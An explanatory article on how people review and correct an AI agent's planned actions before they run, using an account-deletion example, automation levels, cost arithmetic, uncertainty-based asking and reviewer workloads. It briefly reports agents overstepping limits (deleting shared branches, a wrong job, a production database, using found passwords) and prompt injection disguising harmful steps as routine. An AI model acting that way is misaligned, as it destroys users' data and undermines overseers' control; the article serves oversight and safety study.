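# Human Review and Correction of an AI Agent's Planned Actions Before They Run

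## What it means to correct an agent's actions before they run

In pre-execution review, a person inspects the actions an AI agent proposes to take before any of them happens, while the person can still change or stop them. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses a similar definition for software agents, describing them as systems that plan and act on their own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with their environment. That definition excludes AI that only completes the line of code a programmer is typing.

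An action is one thing the agent does to the world outside itself, such as running a command, clicking a button, making a payment or moving a robot arm. A plan is the sequence of actions the agent proposes. It can be general ("remove the old accounts") or detailed enough to include the exact database query.

Suppose a company that sells software by subscription tells an agent to delete the test accounts that nobody has used for a year. The company's engineers created these accounts to try out new features and then forgot about them. The agent proposes eight steps:

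1. Read the company's rules on deleting accounts.
2. Connect to the live customer database.
3. List every account with the date of its last login.
4. Keep the accounts with no login in the past 365 days.
5. Of those, keep the accounts whose email address contains the letters "test".
6. Save the remaining account numbers to a file.
7. Delete every account in the file, together with its data.
8. Send the engineer a count of the deleted accounts.

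Step 5 is wrong. The engineers' made-up addresses do contain "test", but so does the address of a bakery called Greatest Loaf, which pays by automatic renewal and last logged in fourteen months ago. A few other paying customers match the filter in the same way. Step 5 only reads data, so the damage doesn't happen until step 7, which on its own looks exactly like what the engineer asked for.

### One turn of the cycle

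The cycle begins when the agent proposes an action. When the agent runs on a language model, the proposal is text. The model writes a call to a tool, such as a database query with its filter, and ordinary software passes the call to the database. The gate is the software between the two that holds the call until someone has decided on it. A held call has no effect, so it is easy to correct. Changing a query's filter takes a few keystrokes, but if the query runs first and deletes a customer's record, restoring it may be impossible.

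Next the reviewer, the person who inspects the proposal, sees an action representation, which is the form in which the upcoming action appears on the screen. For step 7, it might be the sentence "Delete inactive test accounts", the command itself, or a list of the accounts to be deleted. This is the reviewer's only evidence unless they look elsewhere. They couldn't tell from the sentence that the bakery is included, but they could find it by reading the list.

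The reviewer can then do one of four things. They can approve the action, and the gate releases it unchanged. They can edit it, for example by replacing the search for "test" with a check of the field that marks accounts created by staff, and the gate releases the edited version. They can reject it, preferably with a reason, and the agent proposes something else. Or they can take over and delete the right accounts by hand. The agent uses the result of whatever runs in its next proposal, and the cycle repeats.

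Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers a simple form of this correction. Under manual approval, it asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A request to allow or refuse a single action is called an approval prompt. Manual approval is no longer the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscription plans, where an automatic checker now decides in the user's place, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced. Plan review is the inspection of a whole proposed sequence of actions at once. On the account job, approval prompts could interrupt the engineer eight times and show the bad filter and the deletion at different moments. Plan review shows both together, provided the plan is detailed enough to state the filter. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had learned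 the need for detail by writing plans for agents: "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." The plan "find the idle test accounts and delete them" contains no error for the engineer to catch, because the agent makes the mistake later, when it picks a filter.

Correcting a plan takes more knowledge than deciding whether to approve it. The engineer can refuse step 7 on suspicion alone. To repair step 5, the engineer has to find the cause two steps earlier, know that a staff-created field exists, and be right that it covers every test account. This extra work gets the job done, whereas a refusal protects the bakery but leaves the test accounts where they were. Correction also adds a risk, because a reviewer who misunderstands the database can turn a sound plan into a bad one.

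### Before, during and after

Review before execution is one of several ways to oversee an agent, and people who work with agents combine these methods. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 experienced developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight work.

*A priori control* happens before the developer gives the agent a task. Developers write standing instructions, choose how much freedom the agent has, or list things it may never do. One developer, for example, keeps a deny list of what the agent should never delete. In the account job, a standing rule against deleting any account with an active subscription would have protected the bakery even if nobody had read the plan. But someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and the developers based such rules on failures they had already met or could imagine.

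*Co-planning*, the joint drafting of a plan before the work starts, is the closest of the four kinds to correcting an agent's actions before they run. Developers questioned the agent's choices ("why do you think we need two classes?"), cut large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves when the agent kept misunderstanding. They did this because fixing a design takes less work than changing the code that follows from it.

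*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in. The developers rarely did it, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it ran. The few who tried correcting a running agent found this unreliable. One said that a redirected agent does not get back on track, so the only remedy is to stop it, rewrite the request and start over. This is a reason to correct agents earlier, although it rests on a couple of people's experience with the agents of mid-2025.

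The developers talked most about *post hoc review*, the inspection of finished work. It suits programming, where a developer can read the changed code and throw it away before it reaches any customer. It works badly for the account job because by the time the engineer reads in the step 8 report how many accounts were deleted, they are already gone. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention real losses of this type, from deleted files to a production database erased by an agent of the software company Replit.

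The researchers describe the fourfold division as an organizing device, not an exact picture. The interview questions already separated before, during and after, though participants distinguished co-planning from monitoring unprompted. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 tended to delegate small tasks, which may be the whole reason they could skip the monitoring.

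Approval prompts also fit the scheme awkwardly. A prompt appears during the agent's run, as monitoring does, but before the action it concerns. So "before execution" has to mean before the action, whatever stage the task has reached. Review then differs from monitoring in that the agent waits for the person before it acts. An engineer who only monitors steps 1 to 8 as they run may spot the bakery's name a second after it has been removed from the database.

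### Reliability and safety

People review an agent's planned actions for two reasons, which they often conflate. One is reliability, which means catching honest mistakes and misunderstood wishes so that users get what they wanted. The other is safety, which means preventing serious or irreversible harm, whatever the cause.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, meaning it understands the user's goal but does more than the user would allow, such as using a password it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as its own. It may be redirected by a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing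 this in practice at the time.

Its incident log includes cases similar to the account job. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Both are failures of safety as well as reliability, because a deletion is hard to undo and the job could have belonged to somebody else.

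Despite this overlap, one review step may not provide both reliability and safety, partly because reliability depends on average results, while safety depends on the worst error that gets through. If an agent produces 1,000 plans a year, 50 of them contain an error, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those, ten bad plans still run. If each error takes an hour to fix, the reviewer has saved the company 40 hours and the step is a success. If one of the ten deletes paying customers' records, the result is a disaster, even though the catch rate is the same.

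Reviewers are also well placed to judge whether a plan matches their request, because they made the request. To check for harm, they have to work out what else the action could affect, which may include parts of the system they have never seen. Dangerous actions are also rare among harmless ones. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code.

Prompt injection widens the gap. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison distinguishes accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files, from damage caused by smuggled instructions, and worries more about the latter. Unlike an agent making an honest mistake, an attacker has every reason to make the harmful step look routine and to have the agent supply a good explanation for it. Anthropic withheld the agent's prose from Claude Code's automatic checker because a persuasive rationalization could lead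 the checker to a wrong decision, but a human reviewer usually reads that prose.

For someone who edits plans there is a further trouble. Anthropic's defence is to block the action in all four cases, and for a block the cause hardly matters. For a correction it matters a great deal. If the agent has simply chosen a bad filter, a better filter solves the problem. If a planted instruction led it to that filter, the engineer who repairs step 5 and lets the run continue has fixed one symptom and left the attacker's instruction in place for step 6. Correction assumes a planner that is working on the right task. Where that is in doubt, the reviewer should stop the run. (A step built purely for safety can fail the other way: a gate that refuses every deletion protects all the customers and is useless for this job.)

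### From undersea vehicles to the cockpit

The arrangement is much older than language models. Engineers call it supervisory control when a person gives a computer goals and instructions from time to time and the computer controls the machine from moment to moment. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank gave an early account of it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They considered how the operator's control depends on the degree of automation.

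"Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators" (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is usually cited as the origin of a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer acts before telling the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and decides for itself whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all. Holding an agent's action until a person approves it is level 5. The scale has no separate level for a reviewer who changes the computer's choice and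 hands it back, which is the case of most interest here.

Aviation adopted the same ideas as computers took over more of each flight. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, lists five roles that Sheridan gave the human supervisor: planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Review before execution falls between teaching and monitoring, and a 1995 accident shows how an error can be missed at that stage. The crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia, had clearance to a point named Rozo and entered "R" in the flight computer, where it stood for a different beacon far from the airport. The computer followed the entry and turned the aircraft off course among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit the terrain. In Sheridan's scheme the person writes the plan, whereas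 a language-model agent writes its own plan and the person checks it.

Level 5 corresponds to what aviation calls management by consent, in which the machine may act only after a person has agreed. Level 6 corresponds to management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person objects. The two differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the engineer is at lunch when the agent reaches step 7, the agent deletes the bakery's account under management by exception but not under management by consent.

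Management by exception leaves people with little to do most of the time, which is both its appeal and its flaw. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automated workplaces whose operators had very high responsibility and very little to do. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods took controllers, pilots and dispatchers through incidents in a future air traffic system where controllers would manage by exception. Stepping in early was hard for the controllers to justify, because it slowed traffic, and hard to carry out with their workload, but stepping in late was just as difficult.

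Consent avoids that problem because the machine waits for approval, but it does not ensure that the person understands what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, found that 30 Boeing 757 pilots in a simulated consent arrangement often missed conflicts in the actions awaiting their approval. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control, but leaned towards exception when time was short, the workload was high, or the task was not critical. Two of these conditions concern how busy the pilot is, and only the third concerns how serious a mistake would be. Because the survey measured preferences, it cannot show which arrangement stops more errors.

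## Choosing which actions must wait for a person

Under management by consent, a machine waits for a person to agree before it acts, but somebody still has to decide which actions must wait. The agent can wait for approval before every action, only before irreversible or costly ones, once for the whole plan before work starts, or only when it reports that it is unsure. These four settings would catch different problems in the account-deletion job.

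If the agent stops for approval at every action, the company doesn't have to predict which actions are dangerous. This is hard to predict because the danger depends on the target as much as on the command. A delete command that is harmless in a scratch folder does a great deal of harm in the customer database. But stopping at every action also takes up the engineer's attention. The engineer would have to answer eight prompts, and the first five would be for steps that change nothing. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its prompts, so most stops only delay the action.

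Stopping only at irreversible or costly actions would leave one important prompt, at step 7, and the engineer could focus entirely on the list of accounts. But someone has to specify those actions in advance, and an agent can reach the same result through an action nobody specified. If the gate checks for delete commands sent to the database, it may let through a script the agent wrote a minute earlier that contains the same command.

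A single review of the whole plan shows the engineer the filter and the deletion together, but the list of accounts doesn't exist until the agent has run the search. At the planning stage, the engineer can question the filter but can't yet check the list for the bakery's name. For this job it makes sense to combine two settings, so that the engineer reviews the plan at the start and the agent stops again before step 7 with the list on the screen.

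Letting the agent ask when it is unsure takes the least of the engineer's time. This works for an ambiguous request, such as "remove the old accounts", where "old" could mean one year or five years. It would probably not protect the bakery, because the bakery's address matches the filter exactly, so the agent has no reason to be unsure.

### When a stop pays

The choice between these settings can be put as a sum. Six quantities matter:

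- *p* is the probability that the proposal contains a harmful error.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops or repairs.
- *L* is the loss the company avoids when the reviewer catches an error.
- *R* is the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time and the delay.
- *h* is the probability that the reviewer makes a sound proposal worse.
- *D* is the loss from such a harmful correction.

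Without a review, the company expects to lose *p* × *L* on each proposal. With one, it still loses *L* on the errors the reviewer misses, it sometimes loses *D* on a proposal that was fine, and it always pays *R*. The expected total is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *h* × *D* + *R*. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the condition under which the stop pays:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R* + (1 − *p*) × *h* × *D*

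Suppose each of the eight steps in the account job has a 1 per cent chance of an error, independently of the others, and that an error costs $5,000 in lost renewals, recovery work and compensation. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 per cent. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of bad plans then saves an average of about $232 per plan (0.0773 × 0.60 × $5,000). If the reviewer has mostly stopped looking and catches only 13.6 per cent, the saving falls to about $53.

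Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour costs $15. If the engineer also spoils one sound plan in a hundred, and a spoiled plan costs the same $5,000, harmful corrections add about $46, so the costs on the right-hand side total $61. After these costs, the careful review saves the company $171 a plan, while the careless one loses it about $9. With these numbers, the review breaks even at a catch rate of roughly 16 per cent.

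However, a careless reviewer who barely reads the plan will rarely rewrite it either, so *h* should fall along with *c*. If *h* falls to zero, the review is still worth $38. The worst case is a confident reviewer who edits freely but understands the database poorly.

Harmful corrections also matter more as agents improve, because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more sound plans to damage. If the reviewer still catches 60 per cent of bad plans and spoils one in a hundred sound ones, and each missed or spoiled plan causes the same loss, review does net harm once fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the agent's plans are bad. This is true even if review costs nothing. A company in that position could let the reviewer reject plans but send every edit back to the agent for a second check.

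The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the eight errors are independent. If they all have a common cause, such as a misread request, they occur together and the chance of a bad plan is nearer 1 per cent than 7.7. The careful reviewer then saves only $30, which is less than the review costs. The second assumption is that the decision should rest on an average. A company that a single error could bankrupt will reasonably hold the action even when review costs more than it is expected to save, and it will rarely have had enough disasters to estimate *p*.

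### Actions that can be undone

Reversibility affects the rule through *L*. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times commentary on banking, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB lists four factors that should decide where people review: reversibility, customer impact, value at risk and uncertainty. The first three concern the size of the loss, while uncertainty concerns its probability. Pan would have a person review a large transfer to a new recipient, but not the assembling of documents within tight permissions.

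Suppose the company changes step 7 so that the agent deactivates the accounts and keeps their data for 30 days. Restoring a wrongly deactivated customer costs $200 in staff time and apologies. If that were the whole loss, the careful reviewer would save the company $9 a plan but cost it more than $15.

The average loss is higher than $200, because an action is only reversible if somebody notices the mistake in time. The bakery rarely logs in and may not discover that its account is gone until after the data has been wiped. If the company notices nine mistakes in ten within the 30 days and pays the full $5,000 for the tenth, the average loss is 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $5,000, or $680. At $680, the careful review is again worth slightly more than it costs. The table gives the net value of reviewing one plan under the same assumptions, with a harmful correction always costing as much as an uncaught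 error.

| Loss from an error | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (permanent deletion) | +$171 | −$9 |
| $680 (restorable, one mistake in ten noticed too late) | +$10 | −$14 |
| $200 (always restored in time) | −$8 | −$15 |

The break-even loss is about $400 for the careful reviewer and about $11,700 for the careless one, so a company can't set a sensible dollar threshold without some idea of how well its reviewers catch errors.

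The same figures are a reason to change the action before adding a reviewer. Without review, the company expects to lose $386 a plan with permanent deletion and $53 with deactivation. Switching to deactivation is therefore worth about $334 a plan, nearly twice the net value of the careful review, and it doesn't depend on anyone's concentration. Such a substitute isn't always available, since nobody can recall a sent email or a secret posted on a public page.

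Checking only for irreversible actions would also miss some that a person should review. Step 5, the bad filter, is reversible because it only reads data. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from research, in which an agent drops incomplete records and so changes which population the analysis describes. Anyone could restore the records, but every later step builds on the choice to drop them, and a gate that stops only irreversible actions may not stop the agent until it is about to publish the result.

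### A robot that asks when two options remain

In the methods described so far, a person sets the stopping points in advance. An agent can also choose them as it works, if it has some measure of its own uncertainty. A language model's confidence alone is a poor measure, because the model can be confident and wrong.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early attempt to fix this for robots. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. In the paper's running example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter.

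The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each option's letter serves as its confidence in that option.

The cut-off for these confidences comes from 400 example situations. The researchers marked the right option in each and recorded how far the model's confidence in that option fell short of 1. They then picked a tolerable failure rate, ε. For ε = 15 per cent, the basic method takes the 341st smallest of the 400 shortfalls. If that shortfall is 0.8, then in a new situation the robot keeps every option that the model gives a confidence of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. If only one option remains, the robot acts without asking.

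If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when ranked with theirs. It lands beyond the 341st example in 60 cases out of 401, or just under 15 per cent. In all other cases, the right option is in the set and a person who is asked will pick it, so the robot completes at least 85 per cent of its tasks. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter cut-off so that this guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence for the 400 examples they drew.

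In a task with several steps, what the robot does at one step changes what it faces at the next. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence as one example and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the full sequence.

One advantage is that the model's confidences needn't be accurate. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, the robot still met its target of 85 per cent but asked for help more often, in 86 per cent of cases against 67 per cent with the original model.

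The method relies on strong assumptions. New situations must be independent draws from the same distribution as the examples. The text given to the model must describe everything relevant in the scene, the robot must be able to carry out whatever the model proposes, and the person must answer correctly. In an office kitchen, the robot's plans were right 87 per cent of the time, but it completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, below the 85 per cent target, because its arm and gripper sometimes failed.

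It also asked for help often. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, the arm completed 74 per cent of tasks, against a target of 75 per cent and up from 38 per cent without help. It asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby almost all the time.

For the account job, the engineer would need a few hundred past deletions with the right choice marked in each. An attacker who plants instructions in a file would break the guarantee, because that situation doesn't come from the same source as the examples. ε also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is, so a robot that fails 15 per cent of the time meets its target whether it puts an apple in the wrong place or melts a microwave.

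### Asking when help would help

Work on this problem has grown quickly since then. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, counts 31 papers on agents that decline to act or hand off a decision. In *ReDAct* (2026), for example, a small model proposes each action, and if its uncertainty score passes a threshold, a larger model decides instead. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) criticizes ReDAct's threshold as a rule of thumb. Raw uncertainty scores track errors but give no guarantee until someone calibrates them.

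Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, estimate the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output, given the task and what the agent would have done alone. They use this rather than the agent's uncertainty because an agent may be very unsure about something its user doesn't know either, in which case asking wastes everybody's time. They prove that asking whenever this probability passes a threshold is the best policy for asking as seldom as possible while rarely missing help that would have mattered. This probability is close to *p* × *c*, the chance that there is an error and the reviewer corrects it, in the rule for when a stop is worthwhile.

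An agent that acts alone never finds out whether help would have mattered. The algorithm therefore has the agent sometimes ask at random, even when the estimate is low. It uses the answers to adjust the threshold, and gives extra weight to answers from random questions to make up for similar cases in which the agent didn't ask. At a random rate of 5 per cent, a thousand routine actions produce about 50 questions that look pointless to the person answering them.

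In return, the guarantee doesn't require new tasks to resemble old ones, which is an advantage over KnowNo for an agent whose work changes from month to month. Over a long run, the share of useful help that the agent goes without stays near the chosen limit. The margin around that limit can be wide at first, however, and it shrinks only as cases in which help was useful accumulate. For rare disasters, there may be very few such cases.

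Kiyani and colleagues compared the algorithm with agents that decided for themselves when to ask, using three models on four tasks (medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics). In all 12 combinations of model and task, the versions that learned from the task's text asked less often than the agents did, while missing needed help at the same rate. A version that relied only on the model's stated confidence was erratic and sometimes asked far more often. The models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 7B) were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer agents may be better at judging when they need help. The help came from datasets, database queries and a stronger model, so the tests didn't measure how people tire of answering questions.

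### The play-or-ask game

Unlike these methods, which treat the person's behavior as fixed, *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the person make choices too. At each step, the agent chooses either to play (act on its own) or to ask. At the same moment, without seeing the agent's choice, the person chooses either to trust or to oversee. The person can substitute another action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. In the other three combinations, the agent's proposed action runs unchanged.

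So in the game, a person's oversight has no effect when the agent plays. This is deliberate. The game models settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and it is used to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily. A gate that holds an action whether or not the agent defers is a stronger arrangement than the one in the game.

Their main result is that if an agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch can't make the person worse off, provided that two conditions hold.

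The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, whenever either player changes only their own policy, their value changes by exactly as much as a shared quantity, the potential Φ. The person's value is therefore Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy, and the agent's value is Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the person's policy. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the person's remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, which means the person gets no private benefit from being asked.

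In the proof, the agent's remainder stays the same when it switches to playing, because that remainder depends on the person. Any gain to the agent must therefore be a gain in Φ. The person receives the same gain in Φ, plus a change in their own remainder, which cannot be negative under the ask-burden assumption.

A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players an identical reward. In the researchers' version, this shared reward includes a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then hardly surprising, since whatever is good for the agent is good for the person by definition. The hard part is getting an agent to value things exactly as its user does, which the theorem assumes has already been done.

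Overman and Bayati also derive a weaker guarantee for when the rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from the shared one by at most κ at each step, a switch that benefits the agent can harm the person by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. In their grid-world experiment, γ is 0.99, the penalty for asking is 0.1 and the penalty for entering lava is 50. Even if κ were only 0.1, the same as the penalty for asking, the bound would be 40. The actual harm could be far smaller, but the guarantee would allow a loss nearly as large as the lava penalty.

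In that experiment, an agent trained on a safe map had to cross one with new patches of lava. The overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so overseeing meant replacing the agent's move with a random safe one. The agent and overseer started with violations in about 15 per cent of cases and learned to avoid the lava entirely, and both intervened about 28 per cent of the time.

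The larger test used 144 office and household scenarios, such as granting guests access to a smart lock when the user hasn't said for how long. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky points and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the overseer's choices matched closely. The overseer, standing in for a human, was a separately trained copy of the same language model. The designers had also marked the risky points in advance, attached penalties to them, and made asking plus overseeing lead to a safe next step, which amounts to a catch rate of 100 per cent. In the lava game, leaving detours aside, asking and overseeing carry a combined penalty of 0.2 and avert one of 50, so they are worthwhile whenever the chance of the larger penalty exceeds 0.4 per cent. With a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of errors, that threshold rises to about 3 per cent. An agent trained with a perfect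 overseer would therefore learn to hand over decisions that a real overseer would mostly approve even when they were wrong.

### How many reviewers a stream of requests needs

Each of these settings produces requests that a person has to review. The number of reviewers needed is the number of requests per hour, times the hours each review takes, divided by the fraction of their time that reviewers can spend on reviews.

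Take a company with 200 agents that each propose 30 actions an hour. If every action waits, that makes 6,000 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each they contain 50 hours of reading, so the company needs 50 people who never pause, or 72 who are busy 70 per cent of the time. The slack is necessary because requests arrive in bunches. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and requests arriving at random, a reviewer who is busy 70 per cent of the time keeps each 30-second request waiting for a little over a minute on average. At 95 per cent, the average wait is nine and a half minutes. (A large team sharing one queue can run closer to its limit.)

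If only the 2 per cent of actions that are irreversible wait for review, there are 120 to check an hour. Two reviewers could handle them at 30 seconds each, but irreversible actions justify a careful look, and at five minutes each they need 15 reviewers. Most of the reviewer time a selective gate saves comes from the actions it lets through. If a company also cuts the time spent on the rest, its reviewers will catch fewer of the errors that made stopping those actions worthwhile.

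McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of an AI agent that handles customer service at a bank, while tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up 20 to 25 per cent. The Business Times repeats the figure in arguing against requiring approval for every action. The estimate comes from McKinsey's own analysis, which doesn't set out the underlying data, and excludes fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the engineers who maintain the agent. If the estimate is roughly right, halving the oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, compared with about a tenth from halving the price of tokens.

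That cost arises even when people check only some of the work. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of the agents' runs in a different task, taking on new bank customers. Each run contains many actions. A bank taking on 2,500 customers a year would need one or two reviews per working day.

McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening an account shows why people can't review every action when agents work in groups. The job takes five to seven agents, several conventional computer systems and two to four teams of people to oversee them, and the total cost per customer falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30. If six agents take ten actions each and a reviewer on $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on every action, the review alone costs $30 per customer, which is the top of the new range for the entire job. The reviewer could also miss errors, because two actions can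 each look fine but do harm together, as when one agent marks a document as checked and another relies on that mark to open the account.

People can also approve limits instead of individual actions. The engineer might let the agent deactivate up to 50 accounts, none with an active subscription, and have the gate hold anything outside those limits. Bank customers seem to want something similar. Bautzer's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports on a survey of 46,000 of them, in which 72 per cent of those who use AI would let a bank's agent carry out one financial task, but would cap what it may approve alone at $500. A cap on single payments needs a cap on the total as well, or an agent can make ten payments of $499 without approval. If there are many agents, the total cap has to cover all of them together.

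Another approach is to have software read everything and pass on only the decisions that need a person, as an automatic checker does in Claude Code. Sun and colleagues tested how well eight current language models can pick out such decisions from the records of programming agents. One part of the test used 100 real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, and showed the model only what came before the objection. Organising the evidence into a graph of what the agent did and why helped in most settings, but no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for those sessions. The records covered work already done, whereas a gate would have to pick out these decisions earlier, with less information.

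## Showing the upcoming actions so that errors are visible

Step 5 of the account job is a good test of what different displays reveal to the reviewer, because the error is tiny and the step looks harmless. Suppose the filter picks out 212 idle accounts, of which the bakery Greatest Loaf and three others are paying customers. The engineer could see the step in any of these forms:

| Form | What the engineer sees at step 5 |
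|---|---|
| Plain language | "Keep only the test accounts." |
| Exact command | `WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` |
| List of what will change | 212 names with addresses and last logins, Greatest Loaf among them |
| Dependency graph | A box for the filter, with arrows leading to the saved file, the deletion and the final count |
| Dry run | "212 accounts deleted from the copy, 4 with an active subscription" |

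### Sentences, commands and lists

Plain language helps people check whether the agent has understood the job, even if they can't program. Eight sentences are enough to reveal a missing step, a wrong order, or an unrequested step. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (2024), people compared the displayed program steps with the steps they had imagined, and revised the program or started again when the two differed. But this only works if the reader has imagined each step in enough detail to notice a difference. An engineer who expects the agent to "keep only the test accounts" will accept that sentence even if the filter is wrong, because it doesn't specify how the agent identifies those accounts.

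The command removes the ambiguity. An engineer who writes queries every week will know that the percent signs allow any characters before or after "test", but would still have to think of matches such as "Greatest", "contest" or "latest". The command also doesn't show that step 2 connected the agent to the live database, so an approval prompt that shows a command should show its target as well.

With a list, the engineer only has to recognise the bakery, which is much easier than thinking of it. But if Greatest Loaf is on line 140 of 212, a tired reader may never reach it. Sorting the list by most recent payment would put the four paying customers at the top, above the 208 accounts that have never paid.

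A list lets the engineer spot accounts that the agent has wrongly included, but not those it has wrongly left out. A test account registered as "qa-demo" doesn't match the filter, so it doesn't appear, and nothing prompts the engineer to notice that it's missing. A short second list of near misses, such as idle staff-created accounts that the filter rejected, would help. Lists can also omit indirect effects. If the database removes a customer's invoices along with the account, a list of accounts won't show that.

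### Graphs and dry runs

A dependency graph shows which actions use the results of which others. Step 5 only reads data, so an engineer skimming for dangerous actions would probably skip it. The graph shows that the deletion depends on step 5, so an engineer with only two minutes can see that it needs checking.

Software can use the same graph to work out which actions have to wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that when a person has to approve an action, the system should hold only the actions that need that action's output and let the rest continue. After the decision, the system should check the held actions against current data before running them. If the agent also had to update some help pages, it could do so while the engineer read the list of accounts. The graph doesn't show exactly what each action will do, so "Filter test accounts" is as ambiguous in a box as in a sentence.

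In a dry run, the agent does the job somewhere it can't cause harm, such as a copy of the database. This exposes errors that only appear when the steps run. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), researchers had a language model write programs for industrial robots and ran them in RobotStudio, a simulator. Some programs looked plausible as text but failed because of the geometry when the robot released a part, because the arm couldn't reach a target, or because the motion for recovering from a fault was unsafe. The simulator's diagnostics then helped the model correct them. An expert still had to supervise, and someone had to build the simulated workstation first.

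A dry run on a copy of the system can't show problems that depend on something the copy leaves out. A copy made last night lacks this morning's changes, and a copy with no connection to the mail server won't show that each deletion sends the customer a goodbye email. The dry run's report also has to include the figures that would expose a mistake. "212 accounts deleted, no errors" would be accurate even though the deletions would be a disaster, and the engineer learns about the four subscriptions only if someone thought to include a count of them.

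Step 5 doesn't need a copy at all, because a step that only reads can safely run on the real data.

### A ghost robot that goes first

Robots allow another kind of display, because their actions are movements that a person can preview. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes the software that operators at the robotics laboratory IHMC use to build and run tasks such as walking through a door. The screen shows a solid model of the robot in its current position. When the operator selects an arm action, a transparent "ghost" arm appears in the position the action would reach.

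To draw the ghost, the software looks for joint angles that would put the hand in the chosen place, and scores the solution. A score between 0 and 1 is good. If the score is above 1, the arm can't reliably reach the position, and the ghost turns red. The operator sets the fingers in a separate action, so the software searches back through the sequence for the most recent finger command and draws them that way, or leaves them out if there isn't one.

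In March 2026 the team added a preview mode, in which a transparent virtual robot performs the whole task before the real one does. The operator can see how the movements combine and whether they fit the scene. The preview calculates only positions, not forces or balance. It also doesn't use the robot's cameras. It places each object at a position saved in advance, so if the operator gave the wrong position for a door handle, the preview won't show the error.

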